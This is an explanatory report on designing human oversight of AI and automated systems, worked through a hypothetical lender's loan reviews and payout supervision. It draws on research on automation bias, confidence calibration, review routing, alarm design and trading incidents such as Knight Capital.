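The catch rate falls from 93% to 70%, but officers miss fewer errors in total because the AI makes far fewer, so improving the AI is still worthwhile. The lender might overestimate what share of errors its officers catch in a normal week if it measures them in a training exercise where half the recommendations are wrong.

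Professionals show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms showing cancer into a clinic's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people who seldom see a target miss it mainly because they become less willing to report one, rather than less able to see it.

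Looking for a tumour is different from judging whether a bonus counts as regular income, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to loan decisions. But the same cause could easily affect an officer who has just agreed with 60 recommendations in a row and has learned that hesitating usually wastes time.

Overseers can also lose the skills they need over time. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then expect people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice at the task, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require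 the most investment in training.

She also pointed to research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This is a problem for the lender's shift supervisor. For the loan officers, the loss of practice matters more. Before the lender introduced AI, an officer might have assessed 24 applications a day from the original documents, whereas now the officer reviews 100 recommendations a day. If the supervisor pauses the system after two years, the officer has to return to a job she has barely done in that time, and newer colleagues may never have learned it.

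There is now some evidence of this with modern AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help detect growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of these patients before the change and 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall.

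### Where people did catch mistakes

The best-known counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm gives each report a risk score, but a technical fault caused the system to show some workers scores based on incorrect data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

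The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They were experienced staff making real decisions, so the finding is more relevant to firms than a laboratory test with students. But the researchers could not know which children were truly at risk, so an "error" here means a score that differed from the one the algorithm should have shown.

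Besides the score, the workers had the caller's account and access to the family's records, so a low score could clash with what they already knew. The recruiters had to guess mathematical ability from little more than a CV. The radiologists' results fit this explanation, because the patient's history, which the AI did not have, made them more accurate.

How easily people catch an error also depends on its source. Faulty data can produce a score that looks absurd to someone who knows the case. The workers would have had much more trouble noticing the error if the algorithm had used correct data but given slightly too much weight to a parent's past arrest.

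HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending decisions, argues that human judgement is particularly important in ambiguous cases. How much it helps depends on why the case is ambiguous. If an applicant has just changed jobs, a loan officer can ask for the new contract and learn something the AI did not know. She may have no advantage over the AI when the file is complete and the evidence is balanced.

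People may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

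Human-AI combinations did somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), where g compares the combination with the better of the person and the AI alone. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its outputs: combinations tended to outperform the better of the two with feedback (g = 0.30) but did worse without it (g = −0.31). An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people can learn to discount bad explanations only if they find out which answers were wrong.

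No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so the better results may have another cause. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is late or noisy. This is a problem in lending, where a loan officer may wait a year to learn that a borrower defaulted and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

### Results with generative AI

Most of these experiments tested systems that classify images or predict a score, and the results on those systems' accuracy are now outdated. The findings about people could be too. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise advanced AI, notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. This might have been a sign that the problem was fading.

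Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

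AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which is a small sample. They included only peer-reviewed studies, so the data probably cover few of the most recent models.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis suggested the same, but only three of its experiments divided the work in advance. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Both patterns are correlations, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

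*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more favourable results. People answered 55.5% of its test questions correctly alone and did considerably better with either of two language models. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so copying its answers cannot explain the improvement. The paper attributes this to people's skill at drawing useful information from the AI and checking it for errors.

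Both models date from 2024, so the method is the newest part of this result. The setting also differs from the lender's, because participants could question the AI and work towards an answer with it, whereas a loan officer receives a finished recommendation. If that difference explains the gain, a firm could improve its reviewers' performance more by changing how they work with the AI than by urging them to concentrate.

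Across different generations of AI, people perform better with AI help than alone, but the combination usually does not outperform whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is better alone. Biased advice also shifted people's choices in separate hiring experiments. The evidence that a more accurate AI leads to worse final decisions is much weaker and comes mainly from one experiment with a borderline result.

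The gains in the 2024 meta-analysis came on tasks where people were better than the AI, and there will be fewer of these tasks as models improve. A firm's good evidence that its reviewers improve results may therefore no longer apply after an upgrade.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and let vendors and agencies shift blame to front-line staff.

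A similar thing could happen at the lender. Its committee might refuse to launch a system that makes 50 wrong decisions a day, but approve it because loan officers will review every case. If the officers catch only five of those errors, 45 still get through each day. That is worse than if nobody had proposed human review, because the committee would then have rejected the system.

Evidence supports the part of Green's argument about public trust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. The article warns that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate. It also calls the AI Act's approach to oversight "at best, empirically naïve".

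The child-welfare study is the most direct empirical answer to Green, since it shows front-line government staff resisting an algorithm's mistakes. A blanket claim that people can't oversee algorithms therefore goes too far. But the study doesn't refute Green, because one agency with well-informed workers can't justify a general rule for agencies whose workers see only a score.

Oversight can also have purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects it to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. An applicant who has lost her job may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the AI. This is a good reason to give customers someone to talk to, but only if that person has the authority to change the decision, as In-Mind points out. It doesn't justify telling customers that someone is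 catching the AI's errors.

Gaube and colleagues take a more practical view of human oversight, treating it as one layer of risk management and judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. On this view, a reviewer who catches only some errors can still be useful, as long as the firm does not count on her to catch the rest. Green worries that organisations will count on her anyway, because that is cheaper than fixing or abandoning the AI system.

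Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove people from decisions. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. A private lender has no public vote, but its committee could follow the same order. Before the launch, it would ask for the officers' catch rate and false override rate on realistic cases. If the officers caught only five errors in 50, the committee would have to decide whether the system was acceptable without their review.

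## Designing a check before each decision takes effect

The share of an AI's errors that a loan officer catches depends partly on choices her employer makes before she opens a file, such as which files she reviews, what she sees first, how many minutes she has and what happens when she disagrees with the AI.

Suppose a bus driver applies to borrow £8,000. His latest payslip shows £2,900, including a one-off bonus of £700. The AI treats the full £2,900 as regular monthly income and recommends approval. An income checker sees that the AI's figure matches the payslip and passes the file on. The driver could not afford the repayments on his usual £2,200 a month, and the loan officer is the last person who could notice the mistake before the lender approves the loan.

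### Which files to send to a reviewer

Having officers review every file costs the lender money, and officers sometimes change correct recommendations. Whether a file is worth reviewing depends on six quantities: the probability p that the recommendation is wrong, the catch rate h, the false override rate f, the loss L from an uncorrected error, the loss M from a wrong override, and the cost c of the review.

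Without review, the expected loss is p·L. With review, the lender pays c, still loses p·(1 − h)·L on the errors the officer misses, and loses (1 − p)·f·M on the correct recommendations she changes. Review pays when it lowers the total, which simplifies to:

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the lender should send a file to an officer:

p > (c + f·M) / (h·L + f·M)

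Suppose an uncorrected error costs £400 and a wrong override costs £100, because most people the officer wrongly refuses can borrow elsewhere. A review costs £5, and officers wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations. If they catch 60% of errors, review pays for itself when p, the chance that a recommendation is wrong, is above about 2.9%. If they catch only 10%, p must be above about 16.7%. A lender whose officers catch few errors should therefore send them fewer files until it has improved the review, although a worried manager might send more.

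*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler version of this rule, with one figure for all the errors that remain after review. Under some conditions, review costs more than it saves, however often the AI is wrong. If a mistake cost the lender £40 and officers caught 10% of mistakes, a £5 review would save only £4 on average, even on files that were certain to be wrong.

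The paper also recommends that business, control and risk staff define the losses together, and that they express losses in money only where they have evidence for the amounts. The lender loses a little interest from a wrongful refusal, but the applicant may lose much more. If the lender counted only its own losses, it would send few refusals to its officers.

Suppose the AI's confidence scores sort the day's 1,000 files into three groups:

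| Files per day | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Wrong recommendations | Gain per review if officers catch 60% | Gain per review if officers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 6 | −£4.58 | −£6.58 |
| 300 | 6% | 18 | £7.52 | −£4.48 |
| 100 | 26% | 26 | £55.92 | £3.92 |

With a 60% catch rate, reviewing every file saves the lender £5,100 a day, while reviewing only the 400 riskier files saves about £7,850. The officers then catch about 26 errors a day instead of 30, but finding the other three or four would cost the lender more than leaving them uncorrected.

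Only the shift supervisor would oversee the 600 unread files. Any refusals among them would be solely automated decisions under UK law. To avoid making such decisions, a lender would have to send every refusal to an officer, whatever its score.

A single threshold is also too simple if some errors do more harm than others. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day cost 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of safe water was worth checking if its chance of error was above 1%, while a warning was worth checking only if its chance of error was above 33%. If a wrongful approval cost the lender £600 and a wrongful refusal £200, its thresholds would be 1.9% for approvals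 and 5.7% for refusals.

Two files that are equally likely to contain an error can also deserve different priority, because officers recognise some kinds of error more easily than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how likely the output is to be wrong, whether the reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm the error could do and what the review costs. In the lender's rule, h would therefore vary by kind of file.

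### When confidence scores mislead

The lender does not know p for any file and has to estimate it from the AI's confidence score. It must first check whether the score measures the chance of default or the chance that the recommendation is right. If an applicant has a 60% chance of default, the recommendation to refuse the loan is almost certainly right. Recommendations are most doubtful near the cut-off, which for this lender is an 8% chance of default. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves a similar point for medical decisions: manual review is the least costly option in a middle band of scores, between an automatic no and an automatic yes. The proof assumes accurate scores and a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

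A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is wrong, so that about 6% of the files scored 6% contain an error. Suppose the AI instead gave the 300 files in the middle group a score of 2%. They would fall below the 2.9% threshold and take effect unread. All 18 errors in the group would go through, including about 11 that officers would have caught.

Language models are often too confident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to answer questions and state their confidence. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were. The gap was largest on hard questions, and some models were not confident enough on easy ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for a current model, but they are a reason to test one.

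The lender has to run that test on its own files. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that the same four models were underconfident when recommending films and overconfident when recommending toys. The lender should also check smaller groups, such as self-employed applicants. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites medical research in which sending uncertain cases to people was harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the scores looked accurate on average.

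Developers can often correct a model's confidence scores without changing its recommendations. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), a simple adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.089 to 0.033 and left every prediction the same.

Confidence scores must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. At the lender, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, an AI that gave every file a 5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to choose which files to read. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a milder form of this problem when they had a small language model rate its own answers. The ratings looked well calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong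 ones, and the model used only eight different values for 10,705 answers. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state did much better, though they tested it on one model and almost entirely on one set of reading questions.

Scores can also fail when the lender enters a new market. Yu and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar data to their river model and then tried it at ten other stations. The check sent every case to a person. This was the cheapest policy at eight stations, but only if there were enough reviewers and they made no mistakes. A lender that starts lending in another country should expect to need enough staff to review every application until it has tested the scores there.

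### How many reviewers the lender needs

If a proper review takes ten minutes, 1,000 files take about 167 hours. Officers also have meetings, breaks and phone calls, so each might have six hours a day for reading files. The lender would need about 28 officers to review 1,000 files a day. Eight officers would have under three minutes per file.

Even 28 officers are barely enough. Together they can read 1,008 files a day, so each day that one of them is ill adds 28 files to the backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory in *Queue & AI* to show that waiting times rise steeply as a team approaches full capacity, and grow without limit once work arrives as fast as the team can do it. In their model, it is also rational for busy reviewers to check less, because every minute spent on one file delays all the files behind it. The lender could therefore lose much of the benefit of its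 review during the busiest weeks, even if no officer becomes careless.

Bartolucci and Vivo assume that extra time helps less and less, and that some errors survive however long the reviewer looks. They write the chance that an error remains after r hours of review as:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)·e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the error rate before review, p∞ is the error rate that no amount of review can remove, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Suppose that at the lender p₀ is 5%, p∞ is 1.5%, and a ten-minute review leaves an error rate of 2%, which matches the 60% catch rate used above. On the same curve, a review of just under three minutes leaves an error rate of about 3.5%, so the catch rate falls to about 30%.

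Eight officers who skimmed all 1,000 files would then catch 15 errors. Spending ten minutes on each of the 288 riskiest files instead would catch about 22. Yu and colleagues prove that when staff are scarce, it is generally best to send them the cases with the largest expected saving first.

The lender needs 12 officers to review all 400 files above the threshold. It should also send them about 20 files a day picked at random from the other 600, without marking which ones they are, because otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate in that group rose from 1% to 5%. Twelve officers can review all 420 files, but they will have little spare capacity.

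Routing may also make the officers more alert. Errors make up 5% of all files but 11% of the 400 routed files, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common.

### What the officer sees first

The bus driver's file has an error score of 12%, so it goes to an officer. If the officer first sees "Approve, income £2,900", she may read the payslip only to confirm it. The lender could instead show her the payslips, bank statements and existing debts first, and ask her to enter the monthly income she would count on and whether she would lend. If she enters £2,200, the software would then show her the AI's figure and highlight the £700 difference.

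Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

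When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing measure. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing measure. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing measures removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

The forcing measures made no significant difference when questions with right and wrong suggestions were counted together. They probably led people to reject some good advice. The three measures did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial does not show that recording one's own answer works better than a simple delay. The lender might still prefer to have the officer record her answer, because it shows what she thought before the AI could influence her.

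Forcing has sometimes failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. People who do not enjoy effortful thinking benefited least. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias and add to the fatigue doctors feel when software constantly interrupts them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating.

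The lender therefore has reason to use forcing selectively. It could sensibly start with the riskiest group of 100 files, where its AI is wrong about as often as the trial's AI was. A specific question is also likely to work better than a general one. An officer who has to answer "Why might this recommendation be wrong?" 36 times a day will soon have a standard reply, whereas asking her "How much of this income will he receive next month?" makes her look at the bonus.

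### Why explanations can backfire

The AI's explanation for its recommendation might be that the driver's income of £2,900 comfortably covers the repayments. The figure is on the payslip and the reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is wrong. An officer who checks only whether the explanation makes sense will find that it does, and may trust the recommendation more than if she had seen no explanation.

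The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. *Who Does What?* cites similar evidence that explanations lead people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

Other results are more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations made people 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points more likely to follow right advice or reject wrong advice, though the overall gain was only just statistically significant. The study found no measurable drop in how often people corrected the AI. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), text explanations changed little, but showing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to rely on it. Confidence scores would help the lender's officers only if they were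 accurate.

The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A paragraph about affordability doesn't save the officer that effort, because the officer has to work out the driver's budget to know if the paragraph is right. A link from "£2,900" to the payslip line that contains the bonus takes seconds to check.

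*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends this kind of link for every value that software extracts from a document. It also distinguishes reading a number correctly from understanding what it means, including the period it covers. The AI read the number on the driver's payslip correctly but misunderstood what it meant, which is why the income checker found nothing wrong.

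Another option is for the lender to show the AI's reasons only to officers who have already disagreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether explanations that support the AI's answer help more when a user's trust is low, because such a user might otherwise ignore good advice. Showing the reasons at that point might prevent some wrong overrides, but it could also lead the officer to abandon her correct figure of £2,200.

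### What she may do, and who hears a disagreement

The officer needs more choices than accept and reject. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists four: confirm, correct, abstain and escalate. In the driver's file, she can correct the income and have the software recalculate what he can afford. If she can't tell whether the bonus is a one-off, she can abstain until he sends another payslip. If the lender's policy does not cover how to treat bonuses, she can escalate the question to a senior credit officer.

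The officer can disagree with the AI without anyone's permission, but for risky files the lender could ask a second officer's opinion. The EDPS describes two ways to arrange this. One officer can check the other's decision afterwards, or both can assess the file without seeing each other's answer. The second way prevents the first opinion from influencing the second.

Suppose two officers each catch 60% of the AI's errors, make their mistakes independently, and override the AI if either objects. Together they catch 84% of errors, but the share of correct decisions they wrongly override rises from 2% to almost 4%. With the losses above, paying another £5 for the second officer is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of error is above about 7%, as it is for the driver's file, at 12%. But two officers who read the same misleading summary may well make the same mistake, and then the second adds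 much less.

The experimental evidence also shows a drawback to second opinions. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions from peers followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its correct advice, with no significant improvement overall. A second opinion therefore makes more sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

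If the two officers disagree, the file should go to the senior credit officer, who should not be responsible for clearing the queue. She should also find out why they disagreed. One of them may have misread the payslip, or the payslip may be unclear. If they understood the policy differently, the lender has to clarify it, because correcting one officer would not help.

### Making review a job people can do well

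Even a well-designed screen will not help if overriding the AI gets an officer into trouble. The EDPS describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

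This is a case rather than a trial, so it cannot show how much protection from penalties would raise the catch rate. But the protection is easy to provide. The lender can promise not to punish officers for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, and stop basing their bonuses on the number of files they complete. It should not reward overrides either, since that would encourage false ones. If confirming takes one click and overriding takes a form with six fields, the extra work discourages officers from disagreeing. The lender could ask for one short reason in both cases.

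There is even less direct evidence for rotation. The EDPS discusses a proposal by Johann Laux to limit how long people hold oversight roles, so that they stay impartial. For loan officers, the stronger reason to rotate is to maintain their skills. An officer could spend one day a week deciding applications without AI. At 20 minutes each, she would complete 18 that day, half the number she could review, so the lender would need enough staff to cover the lost time.

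Recent research treats the quality of the overseer's job as part of effective oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers. Most began by grading every answer again, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The participants then designed screens to help them focus on important cases, for example by sorting answers by the AI's confidence.

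One of their suggestions was to give overseers a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that they would not feel obliged to check everything. This would be a mistake for the driver's loan, because the lender could not tell a file the officer had approved from one she had never opened. The lender can instead reduce her checking by sending her fewer files.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. They reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, disagreed about how the assistant should behave and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

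After two months, the researchers added tools to the screen. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page where they could share interesting ones with colleagues. They still doubted that their work mattered, because the university used their feedback to change the assistant only once. The researchers concluded that no interface can make up for a system that doesn't change when overseers correct it. Their study measured how eight people experienced the job and did not measure how many errors they caught.

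The lender can use some of these ideas directly. Officers could discuss odd payslips with each other, or specialise in self-employed applicants for a month. They should not choose which files to skip, since the files that interest them most may not be the riskiest.

In the override record for the driver's file, the officer gives the reason as "one-off bonus counted as regular pay". If the system owner finds many records like it, he asks the developers to separate bonuses from basic pay and tells the income checkers to look for bonuses in the meantime. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor the communication between front-line staff and developers, which would help if the owner didn't act on such reports.

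The owner should also send the officer a short note saying that her correction led to a change in the software. This takes almost no effort and gives her the evidence of impact that the tutors lacked. After the change, the developers have to recalibrate the confidence scores, because a system that no longer misreads bonuses will be wrong about different files.

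## Designing supervision of a system that is already acting

A loan officer can take ten minutes over a file because the customer hears nothing until the review is finished. But the lender's payout software sends most of its 700 daily payments without an employee looking at them. The shift supervisor will usually learn of a fault only after it has affected someone, so her job is to limit the damage.

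### From signal to restart

Suppose an overnight update makes the software pay every loan twice. Seven things have to happen between the first double payment and the return to normal, and the lender needs someone to answer for each:

| Step | What has to happen | Who has the duty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The software records something that the fault changes | Developers | Nobody measures what goes wrong |
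| Alert | A message reaches a person who must respond | System owner, who names that person | The message goes to a shared inbox |
| Diagnosis | Someone works out whether the fault is real and how far it extends | Shift supervisor, with a developer on call | The screen shows a total but not its source |
| Decision | Someone chooses to stop, restrict or continue | Shift supervisor | She waits for permission or for certainty |
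| Intervention | The software stops | Shift supervisor | She lacks access, or payments already in the queue still go out |
| Safe state | Customers' business continues in some other way | System owner, who prepares the fallback | Nobody has the staff to run it |
| Restart | Someone confirms the repair and switches the software back on | Committee chair or deputy | The fault returns, or the backlog goes out twice |

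The choice of signal largely determines how soon the other steps can begin. If the supervisor watches the average payout, she will see nothing unusual, because each duplicate is the same size as the original. The daily total will double, but she may not be sure of that until the afternoon. If the software matches every payment to an approved loan, the first duplicate has no match and can trigger an alert immediately.

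She should also stop the payouts as soon as she has good reason to suspect duplicates, and let the developers find the cause afterwards. An hour's pause delays about 88 payments, while an hour of double payments, at an average of £8,000 each, sends out about £700,000 that the lender has to recover from its customers.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which developers and others review results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A supervisor watching in real time can't be expected to notice that a credit model's error rate has risen from 5% to 6% over three months. The system owner has to assign the tracking of error rates over time to someone who is not also watching a live screen.

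### The time budget

The number of transactions a system completes before someone stops it is its speed multiplied by the time the stop takes. If the supervisor needs five minutes, the lender's software makes about seven faulty payouts. In the same time, a bank's card system that handles 40 transactions a second processes 12,000 transactions.

Those five minutes might consist of one minute for the screen to update, one for the supervisor to notice the alert, two for diagnosis and one to decide and press the button. Better training could cut the diagnosis to one minute, so 2,400 fewer transactions would go through. But even an overseer who did everything in 30 seconds would let 1,200 through.

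The bank can instead start from how much harm it is prepared to accept. If it could correct 200 wrong transactions without lasting harm to customers, it has five seconds to stop the system. No person can reliably do that, so an automatic limit must act first. The lender could accept ten duplicate payouts, which gives it almost seven minutes. That is enough time for a supervisor to step in, provided they are watching the system.

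Regulators of automated securities trading have already drawn this conclusion. The FCA's text of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy. The system must automatically disable an algorithm that reaches the limit and keep it off until a designated employee re-enables it. The rules also require both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk control staff who do not report to that trader to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

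The person then works mainly before and after the fault. Setting the limit takes judgement. If the card system normally peaks at 40 transactions a second but reaches 60 on the last Friday before Christmas, a limit of 50 would stop legitimate payments on the busiest day of the year, while a limit of 500 would be too high to be useful. A limit on speed would also miss a fault that charged customers the wrong amounts at the normal rate, so the bank also needs limits on value and on repeated payments.

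ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator, distinguishes two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and traders should not be able to override it themselves, even with someone else's consent. Changing it requires a thorough review involving the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may continue. ESMA recommends that the trader should have to do something active to continue, such as entering the order again.

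The lender could use the same arrangement. One payment without a matching loan would alert the supervisor, and a third within ten minutes would stop the software. She would not be allowed to raise the limit to clear a queue, because she would be under pressure to keep payments moving and so badly placed to judge whether the limit is too strict.

### Why most alarms can be false

Alerts help only if the supervisor takes them seriously. Suppose 1 minute in 1,000 contains a fault, and an alarm detects 95% of faults but also sounds in 2% of normal minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, the alarm sounds in 95 of the 100 faulty minutes and 1,998 of the 99,900 normal ones, so only about 4.5% of the 2,093 alarms are real.

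Both of the alarm's error rates are low, but few of its alarms are real because there are far more normal minutes in which it can go off by mistake. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% detection even though 21 out of 22 alarms a supervisor sees are false.

In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor would get about ten alarms, with a real one roughly every other day. If each took five minutes to investigate, she would spend about 50 minutes a day mostly finding nothing. After a few weeks, she could dismiss every alarm without checking it and be right more than 95% of the time. She would learn to do this from experience, much as people searching for rare objects become less willing to report one.

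Changing when the alarm sounds can help a great deal. The table compares the original alarm with two alternatives. One has a higher threshold and is assumed to detect 80% of faults and sound in 0.2% of normal minutes. The other keeps the original threshold but sounds only when the measure is out of range for two minutes in a row.

| Alarm | Faults detected out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 minutes | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per shift |
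|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 10 |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 200 | 29% | 1.3 |
| Two minutes in a row | 90 | 40 | 69% | 0.6 |

The calculation that makes waiting for a second minute look best assumes that faults last at least two minutes and that readings in successive minutes are independent. A payday rush could break the second assumption by pushing the measure out of range for an hour. Waiting the extra minute would let through one or two more faulty payouts at the lender, compared with 2,400 transactions at the bank. The lender can therefore wait for a more reliable alarm, but the bank needs its automatic limit to act on the first reading.

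Grouping deals with cases where one fault sets off many alerts. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the system displayed 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five alerts were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without reading them all.

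The trader overrode the soft blocks. The FCA found that the firm's controls stopped $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in error. A person made the original error, so the case is not evidence about supervising AI decisions, but it does show how a correct warning can be useless. One line giving the order's total value would have been more useful to the trader than the 711 alerts.

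A firm also needs enough staff to deal with alerts. The FCA examined trading firms' controls in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Finance Magnates reports in *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* that some firms had not kept their market surveillance systems up to date, which led to backlogs of alerts and stretched compliance staff. An alert about possible market abuse can sometimes wait until morning, but the lender's alerts about double payments are effectively useless if they sit in a backlog.

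### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had never retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders and produced 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders.

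From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of employees, naming the order system and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm. Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that type when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

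Knight had no procedure for halting its order system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Technology staff tried to repair the system while it kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The incident cost an average of about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system before investigating would have been far cheaper.

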